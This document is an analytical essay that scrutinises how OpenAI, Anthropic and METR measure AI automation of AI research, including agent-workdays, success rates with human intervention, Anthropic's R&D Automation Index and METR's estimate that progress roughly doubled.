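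Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use agents. The most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this into 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work and explains why it doesn't measure how many researchers have been replaced.

The hours add up across all agents running at once, including subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. If a researcher starts one agent, it launches five subagents, and all six run for four hours, the total is 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays. The total would be the same whether the agents produced a working experiment or all made the same mistake.

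Agent-workdays are therefore an input to research, like electricity. If OpenAI's next model did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall by half even though the agents had improved. OpenAI has not estimated how long people would have needed to produce the agents' useful output, which it would have to do to convert the figure into a number of researchers. The figure does show how quickly researchers have started delegating work to agents, since total agent time was still below total human time before June.

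Spending on agents has the same weakness. By mid-August the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth of agents a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher. Willison (2026) describes a chart that shows the median staying near zero through February, reaching about $150 in June and climbing steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may come from a higher price per task, or from researchers trying out a new model. OpenAI also sets the prices it uses to value this usage.

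OpenAI's record number of experiments in August is closer to Pachocki's original goal, because running experiments is part of a researcher's job. But compute grew too, and the count might also have risen because people were running smaller experiments. OpenAI calculates the figure per "active experimenter", so it also depends on who counts as active.

A more persuasive piece of evidence, which got less attention, is that OpenAI's researchers have been asking their colleagues for less technical help. Posts in one of the main internal support channels fell, and attendance declined at several teams' office hours for struggling researchers. One team stopped holding them. A researcher with a broken experiment has little reason to ask an agent just to make the company look good, so the agents are probably giving useful answers. Still, most such questions concern problems that take minutes or hours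 to fix, while the definition is about tasks that take days.

### Success rates and human help

Only OpenAI's data on task success bear directly on its September definition. The company used an AI agent to classify work sessions as successful or not, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July.

OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable, but in many research tasks nobody knows at first whether the answer is right, so the remaining sessions probably overrepresent work that is easy to check.

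A larger gap is that OpenAI doesn't give a success rate for tasks that would take a person a few days, the length it chose for its definition. The longest tasks it discusses in the text would take four to eight hours. The published trend also stops in July, so it provides little evidence about the models that staff were using when OpenAI declared the target met.

OpenAI does report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This puts a ceiling on what the agents did alone:

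unaided success rate = success rate × share of successes with no intervention

Agents needed help with more than half of the tasks they completed successfully. If they succeeded at 70 percent of all these tasks, they did fewer than 35 percent without help. Even if they had succeeded at every task, they would have done fewer than 50 percent without help.

None of this contradicts the claim, because OpenAI's intern works "under human direction", and human interns need help too. An intervention might be anything from a one-line reminder to rescuing a failing project. But OpenAI's definition sets no limit on help, so it is hard to see what intervention rate could have led the company to conclude that it had missed its target.

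### Naam's fifteen minutes

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, draws a much less favorable conclusion from the same data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents completed, without intervention, only 86 percent of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeeded unaided 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July's results were no better than the January–July average.

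Task lengths estimated from benchmarks are far longer. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with 80 percent success. Naam extrapolates from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and gets about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's offices. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he accepts that he is comparing different kinds of tasks.

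Some of the gap probably comes from what Naam counts as a failure. Nobody interrupts a model during a benchmark, but a researcher may step in out of impatience or because the plan has changed. If people interrupt one session in ten for such reasons, an agent would need an uninterrupted success rate of about 89 percent to record 80 percent unaided success, since 0.89 × 0.9 is roughly 0.8. Agents reach 89 percent only on shorter tasks, so the measured task length falls even though the agent is no worse. This could explain a good part of the 16-fold gap, but I doubt it explains all of it.

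 Real research tasks come with vaguer instructions and messier code.

OpenAI says success rates rose, while Naam sees no improvement in July. Both could be right if OpenAI's trend includes successes that needed human help, because people may have become better at guiding the agents even if the agents became no better at working alone.

Most of the replies to Naam are about what his figure implies. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the blog that published him, reports that the writer Theo Jaffee agrees with him and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from hopeless to superhuman within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. If he is right, we can infer little about 2028 from a 15-minute limit in July 2026.

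Naam's reading is good evidence that OpenAI was not close to doing research without people, but much weaker evidence about the labour multiplier. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent still saves most of a working day if the task would otherwise have taken six hours.

### Two papers that their authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test of similar abilities. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded its work. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

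One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. The researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistical problems, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

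The agents made poor decisions when those hypotheses ran into trouble. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the paper's authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

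Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software to check whether their setup had caused the poor result. That agent had the opposite budget problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found better data than the Claude agent had, but still ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The team published reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still private. The tests came before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

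These agents' failure doesn't rule out OpenAI's intern, because Kirgis and colleagues set a harder task, with open-ended questions and no human direction along the way. A supervisor checking in each morning would probably have objected to the hand-picked data and told the agent not to settle on one method after five hours. OpenAI's intern would work "under human direction", so its supervisors may supply much of what makes the research worth doing. A fairer outside test of the intern would use well-defined tasks, each a few days long, from unpublished projects, and allow a fixed amount of human help.

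### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast had a number and a deadline, so it should have been easier to grade. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. He expected that programmers would still specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions.

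He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether a throwaway script counted as much as a line in a finished product. Later statements from Anthropic used different answers:

| Date | Share written by AI | Code counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 90 percent, which Amodei calls "absolutely true now" | Code at Anthropic and some companies it works with |
| May 2026 | More than 80 percent | Code merged at Anthropic |
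| June 2026 | Over 90 percent, by leaders' estimates | Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments |
| September 2026 | Over 90 percent | Code contributions, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic had reached 90 percent, yet seven months later the company reported only that its count for merged code was above 80 percent. Including scripts and experimental code, which people often hand over to AI entirely, would raise the share. Amodei may have had that broader measure in mind, but he didn't specify it when he made the forecast.

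Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the forecast in October 2025 and concluded that it had not come true in the most straightforward sense. Later figures support him. The forecast was clearly wrong if "the code" meant code across the industry, since even Alphabet put the AI-generated share of its code at 50 percent in early 2026. If it meant code merged at Anthropic, the forecast probably came true about a year late.

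Amodei still deserves some credit, because he predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. It rose to more than 80 percent in 15 months. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei maintained that the forecast had come true in at least some places, but he rightly called the share of lines a very weak criterion.

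### The target for 2028

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company has already changed how it describes that goal. On the 2025 livestream, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" and a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In September 2026 the company wrote that it aimed to build an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI may have good safety reasons for wanting supervision, but a system that needs a person to fix its projects when they go wrong could fit the later description but not the earlier one.

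OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track such progress publicly, and it could set the pass mark now. For the intern, it could have promised in October 2025 that agents would finish 70 percent of 50 well-defined tasks, each taking a skilled researcher two to five days, with no more than one intervention per task. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before the results are known. Outside researchers could have chosen the tasks and graded the results.

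## Anthropic's September 2026 index of research led by Claude

Eleven days after OpenAI announced its research intern, Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index. OpenAI's definition of an intern set no success rate, whereas the index uses a scale written by an outside group, a fixed list of tasks and a check against staff ratings.

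The index measures how work is divided between people and Claude, not how fast the work gets done, and the division can change a lot without the work going much faster. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, nevertheless called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with figures on how the company oversees its agents and allocates its computing power. Anthropic also held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measures, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum (박정환, 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*).

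### Epoch AI's automation levels

The scale comes from Epoch AI's attempt to list the tasks in AI research, much as the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in ordinary occupations. Epoch AI compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, called it a "best first attempt" and asked readers to report missing or wrongly described tasks. Anthropic used the scale's levels but made its own list of tasks.

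Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels and gives the August results:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, limited help above that | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Roughly 64–74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
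| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

Anthropic gave the share at AL3 or above as more than 90 percent, so the AL3 row is what remains after subtracting 26.

The empty bottom row offers limited reassurance because AL5 is so demanding. Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. If Claude did all of this and then waited for someone to click "approve", the work would presumably still be at AL4. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or five or six for every employee, including those who do no research. Some supervisors probably read everything their agents produce while others approve it after a glance, and both count as supervision on the scale.

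### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic built the index in five steps:

1. It took a random 20 percent of its research staff for each week of July 2026.
2. Claude went through Slack messages and internal documents and extracted about 15,000 tasks that these people had worked on.
3. Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories, about 28 tasks to a category, and then froze the list.
4. A Claude agent gathers evidence of how people and AI divided the work.
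5. A separate Claude model, the judge, reads the evidence and assigns an automation level.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* describes the sample as 20 percent of activities rather than 20 percent of staff. Either way, managers can't fill a randomly selected sample with showcase projects, and the company can't drop tasks that Claude does badly once the list is frozen.

The main weakness is that Claude can only find work that somebody wrote down. Two researchers who discuss over lunch which experiment should get the compute may leave no trace in Slack, while an agent that runs the experiment leaves a long one. AI developers agree that their models are worst at choosing what to do next, so missing that part of research would make the estimated share of automated work too high. Other omissions lower the estimate, since a researcher who gets Claude to fix a script in two minutes probably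 won't mention it to anyone.

Ratings for earlier months are less reliable. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, shows that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, eleven months before the sample that produced the list of tasks. Evidence about those months has to come from messages that people wrote for other reasons. If staff now mention Claude more often, or agents now post their own progress reports, AL4 work would be easier to find even where the division of labour hasn't changed, and the rise since February would look steeper than it was.

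Anthropic could estimate the size of this problem by deleting the agents' own posts from the August records and having Claude rate the month again.

### What agreement with staff shows

Anthropic tested the judge by comparing its ratings with those of staff. The judge chose exactly the same level 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Staff agreed exactly with one another only 35 percent of the time. The judge's higher rate of exact agreement does not by itself show that Claude is a better rater than staff.

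The 97 percent figure is almost worthless as evidence. If the test included the levels in the same proportions as the August index, over 90 percent of its tasks were rated AL2, AL3 or AL4, and a judge that answered AL3 every time, without reading anything, would be within one level on all of those.

Comparing 59 with 35 is also less informative than it seems. Imagine two employees who each match Claude 59 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will both match Claude, and therefore each other, on

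0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35

of the tasks. But they should sometimes agree with each other when both disagree with Claude, because nearly all the remaining answers are just one level higher or lower. If those answers, 38 percent of the total, split evenly between higher and lower, the two employees would agree on another 2 × 0.19², or 7 percent. They should therefore match each other at least 42 percent of the time, and an uneven split would only raise that figure.

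The reported 35 percent is lower, so the two comparisons were probably not alike. Anthropic may have compared Claude with the median of several staff ratings, which would have given Claude the easier test because individual mistakes partly cancel out in a median. Alternatively, the samples may have been small.

Agreement shows that Claude uses the scale roughly as Anthropic's staff do, but not that they use it correctly, because people at one company can share a mistake. For example, a researcher might spend two days working out what to ask, and Claude might then run the experiment in an afternoon. If everybody at Anthropic describes this as Claude's project, Claude and the staff will both call it AL4, though an outsider who counted the two days might call it AL3. The staff also work for a company that sells Claude, and Claude learns how people divided the work by reading what the same staff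 wrote.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties that Anthropic admits. In Anthropic's June test of research decisions, a Claude judge usually preferred the human's step when that step was good, which gives some reason to think that the judge isn't simply partial to Claude. But the test involved choosing between two suggestions, which is a different task from deciding who led a project.

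The errors that matter most are those between AL3 and AL4, which the validation counts as near misses. In an invented case, 80 percent of the work is really at AL3 and 10 percent at AL4, and the judge puts 15 percent of each in the other level. The index would then show 20.5 percent at AL4 (0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 10), about double the true share. Even a judge that errs at the same rate in both directions would inflate the AL4 share, because there are so many more AL3 tasks to misclassify.

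But the February figure makes it unlikely that random errors produced the whole increase. If the judge had been rating 15 percent of AL3 work as AL4 in February, the index would have been far above 1 percent then, unless Claude was collaborating on very little. The judge could still exaggerate the trend if it rated newer models' work higher because they write more confident reports. Anthropic could test for this by publishing a table of how often staff chose AL3 when the judge chose AL4, and the reverse, for February and August separately. An even better test would be for people outside the company to rate the same evidence.

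### What 26 percent could do to research speed

Suppose the 26 percent represented a quarter of the hours that researchers used to work, and that Claude's leadership reduced those hours to zero. If nothing else changed, the remaining 74 percent of the hours would produce everything that 100 percent had produced before, and the labour multiplier would be

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

Supervision takes time, though. If people still spent a fifth as much time as before on the tasks that Claude leads, the multiplier would be 1 / (0.74 + 0.052), or about 1.26.

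The index also leaves out any change in speed at AL3, where most of the work is. If collaborating with Claude made that 64 percent of the work 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10 percent stayed the same, the multiplier would rise from 1.26 to about 1.73. If people spent the time they saved checking Claude's output, the work would be no faster and the multiplier would stay at 1.26. The index would be 26 percent in both cases, so an outsider can't convert it into a speed-up without knowing how much time people spend at each level.

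The calculation also makes the questionable assumption that a share of tasks equals a share of hours. Anthropic does not appear to weight tasks by importance, so renaming log files could count as much as choosing the data for the next training run, where a mistake could waste months. AI tends to take over small, well-specified jobs first, so an unweighted count probably overstates its contribution. Weighting tasks by hours would give long tasks more weight, but it would still undercount short, crucial decisions.

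Weighting the index by importance would have meant defending many arbitrary judgements, so Anthropic had a decent reason to keep the first version simple. It could publish one version with equal weights and another weighted by staff estimates of hours, so that readers could see whether the figure stays near 26 percent.

### July's tasks in other months

Anthropic chose its fixed list in July 2026, after researchers had already had months to shift towards work that Claude does well, so the list may reflect a different mix of work from one chosen earlier. Price indexes that follow a fixed basket of goods have the same problem. People buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so a basket chosen at the end of the period reflects different habits from one chosen at the beginning.

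Suppose the tasks Claude now leads made up 15 percent of research work in January and 26 percent in July, because staff did more of them once they became easy. The share led by Claude rises from zero to 26 percent when calculated with July's mix of tasks, and from zero to 15 percent with January's. Both figures are valid, but the first includes a change in what staff chose to do as well as a change in who did it.

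TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic examined part of this through a comparison with a basket from January 2026, which showed no increase in wholly new tasks done by people. That is useful evidence against the idea, raised at the Georgetown workshop, that researchers will keep finding new kinds of necessary work that only people can do. However, six months is a short time to look for such work, and the comparison doesn't show whether the old tasks became more or less common. Anthropic could check this by recalculating the February-to-August rise with January's basket.

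The frozen list will become less accurate over time. If researchers move to new work that Claude can't do, Anthropic's index will overstate automation because that work isn't on the list. The index will also omit any whole projects that agents take on that nobody would have attempted before. Statistical agencies handle this by updating the basket regularly and publishing both versions for the overlapping months, and Anthropic could do the same.

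### Why a steady rise can look like a surge

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months looks steep partly because the index counts only work that passes a single threshold.

Suppose automation is a continuous quantity, anything above 3.5 counts as AL4, and tasks are spread around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. When the average is 2.8, about 1 percent of tasks count as AL4. When it reaches 3.3, about 26 percent do, so half a level of steady improvement has multiplied the headline figure by 26. Another half level would raise it to about 85 percent.

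| Average automation level | Share above the AL4 line |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1% |
| 3.3 | 26% |
| 3.8 | 85% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern appears whenever many tasks sit just below a boundary. If Anthropic announces next spring that Claude leads most of its research, the underlying change may be no faster than this year's. The index would also rise more slowly once most tasks had crossed the boundary, even if Claude were still improving quickly. The monthly average level, or the share of tasks at each level, would be much harder to misread than the AL4 share alone.

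This argument is only about how fast the change happened. Moving a quarter of the tasks from close direction to general supervision within six months is a big change in how people work, and it fits the growth in agent use that OpenAI reported.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, who read OpenAI's task data as evidence of a 15-minute limit, objects that automation at Anthropic rose but AI progress did not speed up. If Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it while models kept improving at the same pace, its leadership can't have mattered much.

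The objection is strong against reading the index as a measure of how fast research is progressing, but weaker against the index itself, because Claude leading 26 percent of the work should not have produced a visible acceleration. Greenblatt's formula converts a labour multiplier of 1.35 into progress only about 1.12 times as fast, and the 1.35 already assumed that Claude's share of the work took people no time. Companies release a handful of frontier models a year, so a 12 percent change would be very hard to detect. Much of the development of models released by August also happened in earlier months, when Claude was leading less of the work.

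Naam's premise has since become doubtful too. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration appears only when the companies' unreleased models are included. METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and concluded in November that progress had roughly doubled.

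That doesn't show that the index is a good measure of speed. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress through labour alone would take a labour multiplier of about 5.3, but removing 26 percent of the work gives only 1.35. If AI caused most of the doubling, it must have done so largely in ways the AL4 share doesn't measure, such as making AL3 work much faster or finding better ways to use the chips.

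### Whether other developers could repeat it

Campbell reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. The procedure is simple enough, since any large AI company has internal messages, a model that can read them and staff who can check the ratings. 박정환 writes that outside verification would require a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model.

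Without a common method, the companies' results wouldn't be comparable. One company's model might sort its research into 300 broad categories and another's into 2,000 narrow ones. If each category counted equally, a company could unintentionally raise its score by dividing its automated coding work more finely. The companies would need a shared list of tasks, perhaps a longer version of Epoch's, and a shared set of worked examples showing where AL3 ends and AL4 begins.

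Using a rival's model as the judge would address concerns about bias in Claude's ratings towards Claude, though it would not remove biases that all language models share. It would also require giving that model access to confidential research notes. Anthropic could avoid sending the notes outside the company by running an openly available model on its own computers and comparing the ratings with Claude's.

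Anthropic plans for embedded evaluators from several organisations to monitor the index along with its other figures. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that METR's November assessment is separate from the commitment to embed evaluators and began well before it.

As of December 2026, no other developer appears to have published a version of the index. OpenAI has sorted its agents' output using Epoch's categories but hasn't reported what share of its research is at each automation level.

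OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a different shared measure. It argues that developers should compare their models' perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in documents it didn't see in training, so lower is better. OpenAI gives the logarithm of this number as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says its newest models are below 0.8. A monthly series would help with Naam's question, because it would track the models instead of who did the work. But perplexity also falls when a company buys more chips. And two companies could compare their numbers only if they tested their models on the same text, while OpenAI's figures come from its own evaluation dataset.

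## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether AI was making the company's models improve faster. That question is more important than who does the research, which Anthropic's automation index tracks, or how long machines run, which OpenAI's agent-workdays track. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the speedup.

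This claim is about the progress multiplier and attribution, the two hardest things to show. It comes from people outside the company who saw the data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers see much less of the reasoning than of the conclusion.

### Access, interviews and free tokens

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

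METR describes its access as unprecedented. In the list that thezvi quotes, the data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and how much the agents had spent on them
- the history of improvements in algorithms, data efficiency and use of chips
- the computing power that went into different kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
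- code counts, spending on agents and surveys of staff about their own speed-up
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on a wide range of topics, leaving out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information because it was too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. METR would have struggled without them, since an outsider doesn't know which internal spreadsheets to ask for. But it also relied on these employees of the company it was assessing to explain much of the data.

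Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. The access is probably worth more to METR than the tokens, because METR can't do this sort of work unless a company lets it in. That gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with these companies.

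METR's record suggests that this doesn't stop it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then gave METR far more access than before, which reflects well on both.

### The bend in October 2025

METR's main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Plotting the models' scores against time gives a line, and METR compared how steep it was before and after October 2025:

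progress multiplier = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, models that had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, would begin to gain 19. Put another way, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to METR's report, as quoted in an Associated Press story on NewsBreak (2026).

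METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on other evidence and has a wider range: METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which mostly reflects how far the models' scores scatter around the fitted lines. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing or that October 2025 is the wrong place to divide the data. If an analyst picks the dividing date because the scores turn upwards there, the multiplier will tend to be too high, since a run of lucky results looks just like a turning point.

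The doubling also depends on the earlier pace it is measured against, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace for the company were 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of about 1.6 times, and the rest of the apparent speed-up would come from the slow earlier period.

The industry's record, however, suggests that the pace Anthropic has now roughly doubled was already fast by the industry's standards of 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any company began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and focused more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. METR's comparison period begins in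 March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the speed-up.

The 2024 episode also shows that the pace of progress can nearly double without AI doing much of the research, since Claude was then writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. A steeper trend line is good evidence that something changed, but identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because the AECI consists of problems with checkable answers. Models improve fastest at these problems because developers can train on them, so the index may exaggerate how much models have improved at vaguer work such as choosing a research direction. METR also saw cases where growth in the index had understated the growth in real-world effects. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but nobody has shown that a point near the top of the scale represents the same gain in ability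 as a point lower down.

### Three models the public has not seen

The data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that all three are better than any model the public can use.

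Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models. The difference is well within the margin of error. The newer models matter more because they help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

The released models alone could fit a one-off leap with Claude Mythos, which can temporarily produce a high multiplier. Suppose Anthropic's models gained a steady 10 points a year, plus a one-time gain of 7 points in the spring of 2026. By October they would have gained 17 points in a year, or 1.7 times the usual number, even though the underlying pace had not changed. A year later they would have gained 27 points in two years, and the multiplier would have dropped to 1.35.

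Adding models from later in 2026 raised the estimate, which should have fallen if the leap explained everything. This is decent evidence against the one-off explanation, but three models finished within about four months is a small sample, and one of them could represent a second leap.

Unreleased models do create a technical problem. A company may finish training a model months before launching it, so a fair comparison has to date every model the same way. If an analyst dated the older models by launch and the newest by the end of training, and training ended two months before launch, 14 months of progress would appear to have taken 12. That alone would make the recent line about 17 percent steeper.

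Spending can also distort the comparison. A model allowed to spend $500 on a problem will often beat the same model limited to $5, so a rising score can partly reflect a bigger budget. METR at least had the spending data it would need to check for this.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

More computing power is the obvious rival explanation, and METR is confident that it can rule out one version of it, that the acceleration was due to "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Anthropic used more compute than a year earlier, but its use had also grown every year before that.

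On an index like the AECI, multiplying compute by the same factor each year adds roughly the same number of points each year. If every doubling of training compute added 3 points, a company that quadrupled its compute each year would gain 6 points a year from compute, however large its data centres became. Compute could speed up the gains only if it began to grow faster. Growing eightfold a year, for example, would add 9 points. METR saw the training figures and concluded that no such change explained the acceleration.

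That finding covers only the chips used for training. Developers also use large numbers of chips to run experiments, and if Anthropic began expanding that supply faster, its researchers could have tested more ideas and made faster progress without any help from AI. METR did consider whether a shortage of experiment compute might slow Anthropic down in future, but that is a different question from whether a faster-growing supply had already sped it up.

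Rodriguez mentions a hiring spree, a large amount of new data and a big research breakthrough as other possible causes of the acceleration, and reports METR's view that these may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The timing fits Anthropic's index, which shows Claude leading less than 1 percent of the company's research as late as February 2026. It would be strange if AI had already doubled the pace by then. So something else probably changed the trend in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause during 2026.

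This account is plausible, but it requires the original cause to fade at about the time AI's contribution grew. The effects of breakthroughs don't always fade that quickly. The faster growth that came with reasoning models in 2024 was still visible in Epoch AI's data late in 2025, so an acceleration that has lasted a year doesn't need AI to explain it. METR may have had much better evidence than the acceleration's persistence, but readers can't tell because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this part.

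METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The simplest way to apply that figure is to the excess over the old pace:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and everything else alone about 1.2 times as fast. Treating the causes as multiplying each other gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, for AI alone. The two results are close, so the exact definition of the share matters little here.

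The choice of baseline matters slightly more. If other causes alone would have brought Anthropic to 1.18 times its old pace, progress was about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) as fast as it would have been with no further help from AI since the earlier period. The same finding can therefore be correctly reported as "2x", "1.7x" or "1.6x".

All of these are much more precise than the evidence. METR's firmer claim is only that AI probably caused a majority of the acceleration, and the acceleration itself is uncertain:

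| Total acceleration | AI's part if its share is 50% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x | 3x |

A contribution of 1.15 would be useful but hardly alarming, while one of 2.6 would mean that AI had already changed the speed of the field.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on what staff said. For AI to speed up progress 1.72 times through labour alone, researchers would have to get about 3.8 times as much done. The 12x from the October Slack polls would imply progress almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. So either the polls overstated the labour multiplier by a factor of about three, or much of what staff were reporting wasn't work that improves models. The interviews fit the lower figure, since staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and not yet contributing fully autonomously.

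### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. In exchange, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. It found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they hid.

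METR published its own table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. On the main questions, the result for readers is roughly as follows:

| Question | What readers get | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | The AECI estimate and its interval | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| How much is due to AI? | A guess of about 80 percent, with some of the evidence | Most of the reasoning behind the guess |
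| Will something slow progress down? | METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months | The analysis of the individual bottlenecks |
| What did METR see? | A summary | The detailed description of the data |

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the decision on the day of publication. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster. Helping others speed up, he wrote, would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

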